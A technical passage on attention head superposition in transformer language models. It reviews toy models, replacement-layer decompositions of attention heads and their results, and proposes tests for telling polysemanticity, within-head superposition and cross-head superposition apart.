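The highest-scoring answer is correct in every case. Head 1 seems to promote C₁ when viewed alone. This is misleading for B₃, where head 2 cancels that effect, so C₃ scores highest.

Anthropic's January 2024 update describes a later toy model in which five sparse attention patterns, each with its own copying rule, shared two heads. Their arrangement resembled the geometry of features in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but the effect generally disappeared when the copying rules were not sparse. This model had too few heads to give each attention pattern its own. A real head may have plenty of unused output dimensions and still be unable to give two positions full attention weight at once.

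*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes another reason for sharing: what the model should copy from one token may depend on other tokens that the head isn't attending to. This applies even when the current token is always the same. A comment on the post objects that a computation that doesn't map onto individual heads isn't necessarily in superposition, since the researcher may not have understood the algorithm.

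Heads can share work even when they have enough capacity to work separately. If two heads always have the same attention weights, only the sum of their output maps matters. Adding any matrix N to the first map and subtracting it from the second leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as neither resulting map exceeds its maximum rank. A suitable N could move half of every job from one head to the other and make both look polysemantic.

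*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports a similar freedom in trained transformers. The models had to track several independent factors, which they represented in perpendicular subspaces. The task fixed only the heads' total contribution to each subspace, and the heads divided the work in different ways. Some specialised in one factor, some combined to track one, and others contributed to several. Measuring this total contribution revealed the computation even when individual attention patterns made no sense.

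### What decompositions of attention have found

To find jobs in language models, researchers train replacement layers with many more, simpler units. He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which only 64 could be active at each token. Each small head wrote in a single direction. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for 90 per cent of each unit's output:

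| Original heads needed | Share of learned units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a share of only about 25 per cent for units spread over several heads, and does not explain the difference.

Either figure could include simple redundancy. For example, one unit that copies the word "you" drew almost equally on two original heads, both of which perform induction. Most of the units were inactive, and Luger and colleagues point out that single-direction outputs split a general job such as succession into many units, so we can't treat the number of units as the number of jobs.

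For a more direct comparison, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained a replacement with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer and let each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

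Two heads with identical attention patterns can't explain this result, because either one alone would work just as well. But a task may need two patterns for reasons other than superposition. Many features in the unrestricted version attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, perhaps to detect a change. A single head can't subtract one token from another, because its attention weights are never negative and it applies the same map to both. Jermyn and colleagues treated the comparison as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

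*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer into simpler parts. Most of these parts have some weight in every head, and none is confined to a single head. The paper treats this as weak evidence that heads share computation, because a part can have nonzero weights in a head but do very little there.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want an example of a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The line-breaking heads in Claude don't qualify, because each can be understood separately.

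### Telling the cases apart

A researcher first has to decide what counts as one job, and should check whether a general operation predicts the head's response to new content. The next step is to hold the attention weights fixed. The head is then linear, so competition in the softmax can't pass for overlap between directions. The following tests should give different results:

| Test | Perpendicular jobs in one head | Superposition within a head | Superposition across heads |
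|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the dimensions that the head's jobs need | No more than the head has | More than the head has | Inconclusive, because the shortage may be of attention patterns |
| Add content for a second job and read the result of the first | No change | The reading changes | The reading from one head may change, and other heads may correct it |
| Remove the other heads in the layer | Each job's output is unchanged | Each job's output is unchanged, including its errors | Some jobs fail or give a different answer |
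| Split the head into one new head per job | Works without extra dimensions | Needs more dimensions in total | Recovers only part of a shared job |

Luger and colleagues propose the last test for the line-width head, whose three jobs are unusually easy to identify. If the new heads together reproduce the original head and write in perpendicular directions, that would be good evidence of polysemanticity without superposition.

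Removing heads can also distinguish superposition from redundancy. If two heads compute the same thing, removing one lowers the right answer's score. In the three-rule example of superposition, removing head 2 instead changes the scores for B₃ from (0, 0, 2) to (4, −4, 1), so the model confidently predicts C₁ rather than C₃.
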